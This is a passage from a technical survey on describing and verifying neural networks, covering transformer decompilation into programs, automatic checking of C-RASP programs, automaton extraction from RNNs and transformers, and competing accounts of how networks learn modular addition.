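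One recovered program, made up entirely of library operations, copies a list of distinct numbers. The first step stores at each position the number just before it. The second step finds the position whose stored number equals the current number, and outputs the number at that position. Suppose the network has seen 7, 3, 9 and a separator, and has just written 7. The position holding 3 has 7 stored, so the program outputs 3. A circuit would need a connection from every position where the right number might be, whereas the program handles all of those positions with one `select`.

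Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program gives the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, and report the shortest program that reaches that threshold. They trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and measured both generalisation and match accuracy on inputs of up to 150.

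| Kind of task | Tasks with a network that generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks with none that generalised | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

For the most-frequent-symbol task, the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrank to the same three-line method, which computes each symbol's share and outputs the symbol with the largest.

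Layer normalisation caused all five failures to decompile language networks that generalised. One of these networks, a bracket network with a depth limit of three, scored 100% at every length tested, and the networks for depths two, four and twelve could all be decompiled. So a failed decompilation is poor evidence that a network works badly, or even that its method is complicated.

The reverse inference is not fully reliable either. When the researchers retrained the eight algorithmic networks from ten random starting points each, they could decompile 56 of the 80, including at least three that did not generalise. They also tried to decompile six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, this time matching them only on the short ones. They succeeded with three of the six, so even nearly perfect behaviour can come from a mechanism with no short program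 that this method can find. The three successes describe the networks only on short inputs and don't explain why they fail on longer ones.

Programs seem to be more stable than circuits across networks. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different pruned graphs but only one program, since a program doesn't record which head or layer performs each operation. But a program that describes a network at one point in training may not describe it later. In a network that copied strings with no repeated pair of adjacent symbols, an early checkpoint and the final network were both almost perfectly accurate but yielded different programs, and the later program relied more on the MLPs.

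### The bracket program, line by line

For the bracket network with depth limit four, pruning left four lines, given here with plainer names:

```
1. shares  = aggregate(token, selector=none)
2. numbers = f(shares)
3. scores  = project(numbers, unchanged)
4. legal   = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 has an empty selector, so it averages over all positions equally. The result is the share of each symbol so far, including the start marker that precedes every string. Line 2 applies a function to those shares to produce one number each for "a", "b" and the end marker. Line 3 passes these numbers on unchanged as scores. Line 4 converts each score separately into a value between 0 and 1, so several symbols can be legal at once. A positive score means "legal".

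Without the start marker, shares couldn't distinguish "a" from "a a", since both consist entirely of opening brackets. The marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the other shares with its share recovers the actual depth. Huang and colleagues looked at what line 2 does on sample inputs and found that "a" is legal if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the marker's share, "b" is legal if "a" has the larger share, and the end is legal if the two shares are equal.

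| Symbols so far | Share of marker | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | Is "a" legal? | Is "b" legal? | Is the end legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, 0 < 4 | No | Yes |
| a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | No, 4/5 = 4/5 | Yes | No |
| a a a a b | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | Yes, 3/6 < 4/6 | Yes | No |
| a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes, 0 < 4/3 | No | Yes |

This is close to the checker that Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand. The program agrees with the network on 99% of test strings when line 2 contains a fitted numerical function. No library operation could replace that function, and the three conditions are a human interpretation of how it behaves on samples.

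The difference could matter most on long strings. After $n$ symbols, the shares at neighbouring depths differ by only $1/(n+1)$, about 0.09 for 10 symbols and 0.007 for 140. Exact conditions work at any length, but a learned function has to place its boundaries more precisely as strings get longer. This may be why the network starts to make mistakes beyond 100 symbols, although Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

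Other bracket networks have messier programs. The program for depth twelve takes 14 lines and contains two element-wise functions that partly offset each other. After a single "a", for instance, the first lowers the score for another "a" and the second raises it again.

### Checking a program automatically

When a description is a program, software can try to prove things about it for inputs of every length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic checker for C-RASP, a counting-based language in the RASP family. Huang and colleagues proved that a restricted part of D-RASP, with rounded numbers and no position variable, expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

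A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each of which has a value at every position. The expression $\#(e)$ counts the positions up to and including the current one where $e$ is true. Four rules recognise balanced brackets of any depth:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_a &:= \#(a) \\
C_b &:= \#(b) \\
V &:= C_a < C_b \\
D &:= (\#(V) = 0) \wedge (C_a = C_b)
\end{aligned}
$$

$V$ marks a violation, a point where more brackets have closed than opened. The program accepts a string if $D$ is true at its last symbol. The illegal string "a b b a" shows why the program has to count violations:

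| | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $C_b$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $V$ | false | false | true | false |
| $\#(V)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $D$ | false | true | false | false |

At the end the two counts are equal and $V$ is false, but the earlier violation still makes $D$ false.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has good checking tools. Every Lustre variable is an endless stream of values, one per time step. If the input `I` is 0 for "a" and 1 for "b", the rule $C_a := \#(a)$ becomes:

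```
Na = if I = 0 then 1 else 0;
Ca = (0 -> pre(Ca)) + Na;
```

Here `pre(Ca)` is the value of `Ca` one step earlier, and `0 ->` supplies a zero at the first step, when there is no earlier value. On "a a b", `Na` is 1, 1, 0 and `Ca` is 1, 2, 2.

A typical question is language inclusion: does one program accept only strings that another also accepts? Suppose the first program is the four rules with a depth limit added, so that its violation rule becomes $V_1 := (C_a < C_b) \vee (C_b + 4 < C_a)$, and the second is the original. Call their final rules $D_1$ and $D_2$. Both read the same input stream, which has a marker after the last symbol, and the checker has to establish this condition at every step:

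$$\text{check}\quad \top \rightarrow \big(\neg(\textit{valid} \wedge I = \textit{end}) \,\vee\, \neg\,\text{pre}(D_1) \,\vee\, \text{pre}(D_2)\big)$$

The arrow is a Lustre operator that makes the condition true at the first step and applies the formula in brackets afterwards. The formula requires that whenever a valid input has just ended and the first program accepted it, the second program accepted it too. In this example, the proof can go one symbol at a time, because every violation in the second program is also a violation in the first, so the second program's violation count never exceeds the first's. If the first count is zero at the end of a string of any length, the second must be zero too. The reverse inclusion fails because the second program accepts a string of five "a"s followed by five "b"s, but the first doesn't.

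Kind 2, the tool that does the checking, either proves the condition or returns a counterexample. In one set of experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave their system a correct program and had it search for a smaller equivalent. Each time Kind 2 found a string on which a candidate was wrong, the system added that string to the examples guiding the search. The system found a proven equivalent within the 300-second limit for 15 of 18 languages.

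| Language | Rounds | Search time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets, any depth | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most two | 27 | 63.9 | 90.8 |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most three | 12 | no program found | no program found |
| Some "a"s, then as many "b"s, then as many "c"s | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |
| Even number of "a"s and nothing else | 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

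No tool can answer such questions for every C-RASP program. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that even whether a program recognises a trivial language is undecidable. Kind 2 may therefore run out of time without an answer. Any proof it does return covers strings of every length.

### The checked program is not the trained network

Jiang and colleagues found their programs by random search on labelled strings, not by extracting them from transformers, and they call C-RASP a surrogate model. They also note that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP start from idealised transformers, so they don't cover networks trained in the ordinary way.

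There are two gaps between a proof and the bracket network. The third condition makes the end legal only if the shares of "a" and "b" are equal, so the end is never legal while a bracket is open. But the condition is only a reading of the function in line 2, and the program containing that function disagrees with the network on about 1% of strings. A proof about the condition doesn't rule out violations on those strings, and a program that matched the network on only 90% of strings, the threshold for success, would leave up to a tenth of all strings unchecked.

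### Building the network to fit the program

One way to narrow the gap is to train a network that is easy to translate into a program. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a Discrete Transformer whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each layer adds numbers to the list without changing the existing ones. During training, the choices inside the network gradually become discrete, until each attention head copies a value from a single position and each small MLP reads just two numbers. Statistical tests then identify where each head copies from, and a search over formulas finds an expression for each MLP. For the task of computing whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the result simplifies to $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$.

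The extracted programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and 98% on balanced brackets. The restrictions make the network less powerful because a head that copies one value cannot average over an entire string in one step, as an ordinary head can. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks needing information from many positions may require more layers as the input grows. The formulas are approximations that need checking, since they come from sampled inputs and outputs.

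*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) adds that check for small networks that learn relations in family trees and graphs. For each logical case, the method computes an interval that must contain the network's output. One network's output for "has a father" always lies between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if the person has a father in the data, and between −8.4355 and −8.4354 otherwise. A positive output means "yes", so the network provably computes that rule on family trees of any size. A second check compares the extracted rule with the intended one.

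Both checks succeeded in 74 of 100 training attempts on the main tasks. Six of the ten networks trained on the relation "sister of" made no errors on validation or test data, but the method proved only one of the ten correct. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, without the rounding that happens on a real computer.

The most direct solution is to skip training. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues had a language model read a task description in plain English and write a Python program that sets every weight of a small network. They proved that 12 of 15 such networks give the exact answer for every input in a stated domain. For one of the 12, they first had to correct a single constant that had made every weekday wrong by one. Two of the other three perform tasks with no exact answer, and the third computes income tax to within $1.90.

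These proofs account for rounding. The standard 32-bit number format stores every whole number up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, exactly. If a network's weights and inputs are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than $2^{24}$, the computer never rounds, whatever order it adds them in. A proof in whole-number arithmetic then applies to the network as it runs. For a network that validates card numbers, one such check covered all $10^{16}$ possible 16-digit strings in a tenth of a second by going through the digits one at a time and tracking 145 reachable states.

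The guarantee holds only within the domain. A network for shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 but outputs 4,096 for anything longer, with no warning. Running some of the networks in a less precise number format can also break them. The method also worked on new tasks. The researchers gave each of 30 new specifications to a new session of Claude Opus 5.5, and 25 of the sessions produced a network on the first attempt that the researchers could prove exact.

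Building a network this way requires a full specification of what it should do, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. The systems that people most want guarantees about have no such specification. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or in any other programming language. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model reduces to a simple program, though it might contain small programs for particular tasks. The copying method described above is a good candidate, since other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that work this way.

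## Finite-state machines as descriptions

C-RASP programs can count without limit, so no tool can check all of them. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state is its only record of the symbols it has read. It can therefore express less, but a simple search can answer many questions about its behavior on every possible input.

### A machine for the bracket task

The standard version is the deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a set of accepting states $F \subseteq Q$ and a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$, which gives one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The automaton reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts it if it ends in a state in $F$.

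For brackets nested at most four deep, five states are enough if every input is legal. An automaton that has to handle any string needs a sixth state for strings that have already broken a rule.

| State | Next state after "a" | Next state after "b" | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 1 | reject | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 | reject | 3 | No |
| reject | reject | reject | No |

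Given "a b b a", the automaton moves from state 0 to state 1, back to state 0, and then to the reject state, where it stays. The table also shows which symbols can legally come next. A symbol is legal if it doesn't lead to the reject state, and the string can legally end in state 0.

No smaller automaton works, because strings at different depths need different sequences of closing brackets to complete them. An automaton for brackets of unlimited depth would therefore need infinitely many states.

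### Checking a property by search

A model checker is a program that checks whether any state a machine can reach violates a given property. For example, the property might be that a string can never legally end after an odd number of symbols. This follows from the safety property about open brackets, since an odd number of brackets can't balance.

The checker adds a two-state monitor that tracks whether the number of symbols so far is even or odd, and then explores pairs of states. From (0, even), "a" leads to (1, odd) and "b" leads to (reject, odd). The checker follows both symbols from each new pair until it finds no more, which gives seven pairs in total. The pair (0, odd) would violate the property, but it is not among the seven, so the property holds for strings of every length.

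If the machine had a faulty transition from state 3 to state 1 on "b", the same search would reach (0, odd) and return the string "a a a b b" as a counterexample.

The same kind of search decides language inclusion. The checker runs two automata side by side and looks for a pair of states in which the first accepts and the second doesn't. These searches always finish because there are finitely many pairs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a similar result for Büchi automata, which read infinite inputs. The time needed to decide whether a Büchi automaton accepts any input grows linearly with the number of states and transitions.

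### What automata and C-RASP can each express

Neither kind of description is simply more powerful than the other. The limits on C-RASP in this table come from results that Jiang and colleagues cite.

| Strings to accept | Finite automaton | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets, depth at most four | 6 states | 4 rules |
| Balanced brackets, any depth | Impossible | 4 rules |
| More "a"s than "b"s | Impossible | 1 rule |
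| An even number of "a"s, with other symbols allowed | 2 states | Impossible |
| The latest symbol other than "e" is "b" | 2 states | Impossible |

The fourth row is the parity problem. C-RASP can handle strings made up only of "a"s, because it can test whether a position is even, but position no longer gives the number of "a"s once other symbols appear. When Jiang and colleagues' system searched for programs for parity and other languages that C-RASP cannot express, no program reached 80% accuracy, even on the training examples.

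This limitation may make C-RASP a better match for transformers. Jiang and colleagues state that transformers can't be trained on either of the last two languages, and cite a conjecture that C-RASP captures exactly the languages on which transformers generalise to longer strings. Their statement seems too strong for strings of limited length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that scored 100% in tests on a language requiring an even number of each of two symbols.

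C-RASP can't offer checks that always finish. An analyst who needs them can limit the nesting depth and use an automaton instead. The automaton still covers strings of every length, but it doesn't describe how the network handles deeper nesting.

The number of states can also grow quickly. With one kind of bracket, each extra level of depth adds one state. With two kinds, such as round and square, the automaton must track which kinds are open and in what order, which takes 32 states for depth four, including the reject state, and 8,192 for depth twelve. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes a wider class of nested languages for which the number of states grows exponentially with depth. A transformer can avoid this growth by using successive layers to process successive levels of nesting, so an automaton may be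 far larger than the network it describes.

Any yes-or-no classifier with a maximum input length has an exact finite automaton, because an analyst could give every possible string its own state. For strings of up to 150 brackets, that would take about $2.9 \times 10^{45}$ states, so the useful question is whether a small automaton exists.

### Extracting an automaton with queries

Researchers first extracted automata from recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. An RNN reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, which holds everything it retains about earlier symbols. It is already a deterministic state machine, though it may have infinitely many states. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide for every RNN whether it accepts at least one string, which is a good reason to look for a finite substitute.

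Early methods divided the space of possible vectors into cells and treated each cell as a state. In 1996, Omlin and Giles cut each coordinate into equal intervals, in networks with eight hidden values. Two intervals per coordinate give 256 cells for such a network, but about $10^{77}$ for a vector of 256 numbers. Other researchers grouped the vectors they observed into a chosen number of clusters. Both approaches fix the cells in advance, so neither can detect and separate two states that it has wrongly merged.

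In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs answers to two kinds of query. The answer to a membership query is whether the network accepts a given string, which takes one run of the network to find. The answer to an equivalence query is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings, with a counterexample if it doesn't.

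The bracket task shows how L\* adds states. Here, the network accepts a string if it marks every symbol and the end as legal. It accepts the empty string and rejects both "a" and "b", so L\* first proposes two states and puts "a" and "b" in the same one. This automaton accepts "b b", which the network rejects, so L\* gives "a" and "b" different states. The next counterexamples are "a a b b", "a a a b b b" and "a a a a b b b b". Each of these three adds one state, which brings the total to six.

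Equivalence queries are the difficult part because nobody can compare the automaton with the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second, rough model by dividing the RNN's vectors into cells, starting with a single cell. They explored the two models together until the models classified a string differently, and then ran the network on that string. If the automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample for L\*. If the rough model was wrong, they split one of its cells in two.

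Every counterexample found this way is genuine, and every state in the automaton reflects a real difference in how the network treats particular strings. But the two models can agree while both differ from the network. For some RNNs the automaton grew to more than 30,000 states, so the researchers set limits on time and size and used the last automaton L\* had produced.

The method was very good at exposing failures. Some of the RNNs had scored 100% on both training and test data, yet Weiss and colleagues easily found strings that these networks misclassified. The method is less suited to proving that a network has no failures. If the bracket network made mistakes only on strings of more than 100 symbols, a search through short strings would stop at the correct six-state automaton and miss every mistake.

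Transformers pose a further problem because the vector at one position is not a complete state. Later positions can attend to any earlier position, whereas an RNN's current vector determines how the network will respond to all later input. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) adapts the L\* approach by using the transformer's internal representations in place of the RNN's state vector.

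### Automata built from recorded runs

Other methods start from a fixed set of recorded runs. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) record the inputs, hidden vectors and outputs of an RNN. They arrange these runs as a tree, in which runs share a branch until their inputs fall into different classes. Each state in the tree has a box, which gives an interval for each coordinate and contains the hidden vectors recorded at that state. The algorithm then merges states if the centres of their boxes point in similar directions and the states are either both accepting or both non-accepting. Each merged state gets a box large enough to contain both original boxes.

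The transitions carry intervals too, so these automata can read real numbers as well as symbols from a finite alphabet. Merging only adds accepted strings, so the automaton accepts every recorded string that the RNN accepted, and usually others.

That makes the automaton an over-approximation of only the recorded runs. Slimi and colleagues acknowledge that with too few recordings the automaton may reject strings the RNN accepts. For example, if the recordings included no brackets nested four deep, the automaton might have no transition for a fourth opening bracket. A proof that the automaton never accepts a certain kind of string would then not apply to the RNN, so the automaton is not a sound abstraction.

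The experiments used simple tasks based on the seven Tomita languages (a standard set of small languages over two symbols) and seven versions with real-number inputs. The extracted automata had between one and four states and agreed with the RNNs on 100% of the test inputs. These results replace those in the workshop version, which the researchers corrected after finding errors in their code.

Hong and colleagues show how much a proof about an extracted automaton can leave unproven about the network. They use register automata, which can also store a few earlier numbers for comparison and so recognise patterns such as a strictly increasing sequence. They learn each automaton from a network's answers, then use an exact checker to search for a small change to an input that changes the automaton's answer. If the checker finds one, they also run the network on the changed input.

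The researchers applied this method to 19 tasks, with an RNN and a transformer for each, and five ways of measuring the size of a change. The method reached a conclusion for 180 of the 190 combinations. In 142, a change found through the automaton also altered the network's answer. In the other 38, the researchers accepted the automaton as a faithful and stable substitute for the network. Along the way, they discarded 1,837 changes that altered the automaton's answer but not the network's.

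A single run of the network can confirm a counterexample but cannot show that none exist. Hong and colleagues accepted an automaton only if it disagreed with the network on at most 30 of 600 fresh samples. For one round of testing, this implies with 95% confidence that the two agree on at least 90% of inputs from the same distribution. They state that the stability guarantee covers the automaton, and that the network may still change its answer where the automaton does not.

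### Weighted automata

Language models output probabilities, which an automaton that only accepts or rejects can't represent. A weighted automaton outputs a number. It carries a vector with one entry per state, and each symbol $\sigma$ multiplies the vector by a matrix $M_\sigma$:

$$f(w_1 \cdots w_n) = \lambda^{\top} M_{w_1} \cdots M_{w_n}\, \mu$$

Here $\lambda$ is the starting vector, and $\mu$ turns the final vector into a single number. Two states are enough to compute the depth of a bracket string:

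$$\lambda = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad M_a = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_b = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \mu = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first entry of the vector stays at 1, while the second goes up by 1 for each "a" and down by 1 for each "b", with no limit on the depth.

An analyst can recover such an automaton from a table of outputs called a Hankel matrix. It has a row for each beginning $p$ and a column for each ending $s$, and each entry is the output $f(ps)$ for the combined string. Part of the table for depth looks like this:

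| Beginning | Ending: (none) | Ending: a | Ending: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a a | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The bottom row is twice the middle row minus the top row. In the full infinite table, every row is a combination of the same two rows, so the matrix has rank two. By a classical theorem, this rank equals the smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute the function. Spectral learning fills in a finite part of the table by running the network, finds a nearby matrix of low rank, and calculates $\lambda$, $\mu$ and the matrices $M_\sigma$ from it.

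Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, apply this to a very simple transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and no information about position. They first rewrite attention as an RNN. For a fixed query vector $q$, the RNN needs only the total attention weight so far, $Z_i$, and the weighted average so far, $m_i$. A symbol with key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ updates them as follows:

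$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} + e^{q^{\top} k_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{Z_{i-1}}{Z_i}\, m_{i-1} + \frac{e^{q^{\top} k_i}}{Z_i}\, v_i$$

The final average is exactly the output of the attention head. But a transformer computes its query from the current symbol, so an RNN built around one query gives the right answer only for strings ending in that symbol. If the model doesn't use positions, an RNN that keeps a separate total and average for each symbol in the alphabet should give the right answer for every string.

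The next step is to build the Hankel matrix for all beginnings and endings of up to $\theta$ symbols and to approximate it with a matrix of rank $r$. If the approximation is off by at most $\eta$, then for every string $w$ of up to $\theta$ symbols the weighted automaton $A$ and the RNN $R$ satisfy

$$|f_A(w) - f_R(w)| \le C(\theta, |\Sigma|, r)\,\eta$$

where $C$ grows polynomially. Unlike the agreement rates above, this bound covers every string up to the cutoff. For longer strings, the researchers rely on such strings being rare, which isn't enough to establish a safety property.

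The size of the table is the main obstacle. With two symbols and a cutoff of 10, it has about 4.2 million entries. With a cutoff of 50, the length of the longest strings in the bracket network's training data, it has about $5 \times 10^{30}$. A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of symbols, which would make the table larger still. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the method on real transformers, and they expect any automaton-based approach to face a similar trade-off.

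Even when we have a weighted automaton, checking its properties can be impossible. Bollig presents a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton (a weighted automaton whose weights are probabilities), whether it accepts some string with probability at least 1/4. If it accepts no such string, the probability always stays below 1/4, which is the kind of safety property people would want to check.

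### Testing whether a network contains the states

An extracted automaton may predict a network's outputs without matching anything inside it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested for internal states using data from a known hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between states at random and emits a random symbol in each one. This model had four states and six symbols. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict the next symbol without seeing the states.

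The task had three versions. In the easy one, three of the four states emit a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard one, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time, so the symbols give little information about the state. The medium version falls in between. X trained five networks on each version, and all 15 came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction loss.

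X then sorted each network's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and counted how often one cluster followed another on new sequences. The first three rows of the table show how far these frequencies were from the true transition probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For the remaining rows, X intervened on the networks.

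| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, shuffled cluster labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Extra change in output when a swapped-in activation comes from a different cluster | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Output error after forcing the correct cluster centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
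| Output error after forcing a wrong cluster centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy version, the trained and untrained networks give almost the same transitions. The symbols reveal so much about the state that even random weights preserve the pattern, so successfully recovering the transitions doesn't show that the network learned them. The medium version provides the best evidence for learned states, because training reduced the transition error and the interventions changed the output as the four-state description predicts.

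In the hard version, the four-state description fails, even though the source still has four states and the networks predict almost as well as possible. The transitions are no better than with shuffled labels, and forcing the wrong cluster has almost the same effect as forcing the right one. The pattern is similar with a second set of transition probabilities.

A likely reason is that the best predictor uses the probability of each source state given the symbols so far, and these probabilities can vary continuously. When the symbols reveal the state clearly, the probabilities cluster around a few points, and a small automaton is a reasonable approximation. When the symbols are ambiguous, the probabilities spread out, and any division into a few cells merges situations that call for different predictions.

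The test also favored the four-state description, because X gave the clustering method the number of states and used the true states to label the clusters. Neither piece of information is available for a language model trained on ordinary text, and X does not claim that such models work as state machines.

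## Algorithmic summaries as descriptions

An algorithmic summary states a network's method in a sentence or formula, such as "the network compares the number of opening brackets with the number of closing ones". It is much shorter than a finite-state machine, which lists every state and transition. However, it doesn't specify where in the network each step happens, or what happens when the method fails. For example, the summary above doesn't help readers find the long strings that the bracket network gets wrong.

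Because a summary omits so much, the same one can apply to networks of different sizes and architectures. This makes it useful for comparing networks, but also makes it hard to determine whether two networks really use the same method. Researchers have studied this question mainly using modular addition.

### The clock

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number $n$. With $n = 12$, as on a clock face, 8 + 6 gives 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers trained on this task and concluded that the models add by rotation. Other researchers later named this method the clock.

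The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi f/n$ and the frequency $f$ is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrapping at $n$ takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network stores a point's coordinates, not its angle, so it has to combine them using two identities from trigonometry:

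$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$
$$\sin \omega(a+b) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b + \cos \omega a \sin \omega b$$

For 3 + 5 with $n = 7$ and $f = 1$, the number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is the position of 1 on the circle, which is correct because 3 + 5 equals 1 modulo 7.

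Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos \omega(a+b-c)$, which is 1 if $c$ is right and lower otherwise. With one frequency, the right answer's lead can be tiny. For $n = 59$, the best wrong answer scores 0.994. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the network therefore does the same addition on several circles at once, each with its own frequency, and adds up the scores. With frequencies 1 and 11, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.77.

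### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues argued later in 2023 that some networks use a different method, which they called the pizza. Their transformers differed in how attention worked. In some, training could adjust the attention weights as usual, while in others every position always got equal weight. Equal attention simply adds the two points as vectors:

$$(\cos \omega a + \cos \omega b,\ \sin \omega a + \sin \omega b) = 2\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

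For 3 + 5 with $n = 7$, the result is (−1.12, −0.54), which points towards 4, half of 8. The MLP still has to double this angle to get the answer.

In the pizza algorithm, unlike the clock, the length of the vector depends on the difference $a - b$. It shrinks almost to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, and the network then has to rely on its other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on $a - b$ to tell the two algorithms apart, and reported that some networks contained both.

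### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a summary that covers both. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a problem with a large $n$ into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, one can add 45 and 56 modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. Modulo 7 the sum is 3 + 0 = 3, and modulo 13 it is 6 + 4 = 10. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 that leaves both remainders.

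The theorem doesn't help when $n$ is prime, but networks also learn to add modulo primes, so McCracken and colleagues loosened it. Suppose a neuron's response follows a wave of frequency 11. If $n = 66$, the wave repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 all get the same response, and the neuron in effect detects a remainder modulo 6. If $n = 67$, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, and the responses to 0, 6, 12 and 18 are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. The neuron still picks out roughly the same set, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer approximately, and the network outputs the number that best fits all of them.

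They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For $n = 59$, their bound implies that four random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time.

The experiments covered both types of transformer and plain MLPs, with one to four layers. In all three, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The researchers could replace the inputs to an MLP's neurons with fitted sine waves and keep 100% accuracy, although transformers needed extra terms after the first layer. When $n$ was 66, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

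The link to the theorem is looser than the name suggests. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sine wave satisfies their definition of an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets adds little once we know that the neurons follow sine waves. The sine fits and the number of frequencies are better evidence, but even these have exceptions. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding of the inputs use about $n/2$ frequencies, and the researchers don't know why. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on a single frequency, though a lone neuron is very different from the wide networks in these experiments.

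### One algorithm or two?

Part of this disagreement was factual. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues checked whether networks with trained attention multiply coordinates, as the clock algorithm requires. They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and looked at the inputs to its MLP neurons for one frequency. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc that vector addition produces, as in a pizza network.

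They then trained hundreds of networks with $n = 59$ and recorded which pair of numbers made each neuron respond most. In both types of transformer, these pairs clustered where $a = b$. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the two types were 0.024 apart. A network built to add the vectors directly was 0.097 from one and 0.124 from the other. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

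This conclusion concerns the step where the networks first combine the two numbers. In later layers they do form a circle for the sum, so the clock is still a fair description of how they score the answers. It may also describe other architectures better. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a model that generates an image of the answer, and found the separate sines and cosines in its attention layer and their products in its MLP.

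The rest of the disagreement depends on how much detail a summary has to include before two networks count as different.

| Level of detail | Transformers with trained and with equal attention |
|---|---|
| The answer to each question | Same |
| The overall method: combine clues from several frequencies | Same |
| How one frequency combines the two numbers | Different in the 2023 accounts, nearly the same in the 2025 measurements |
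| Which frequencies the network uses | Varies between training runs, depending on the random starting weights |

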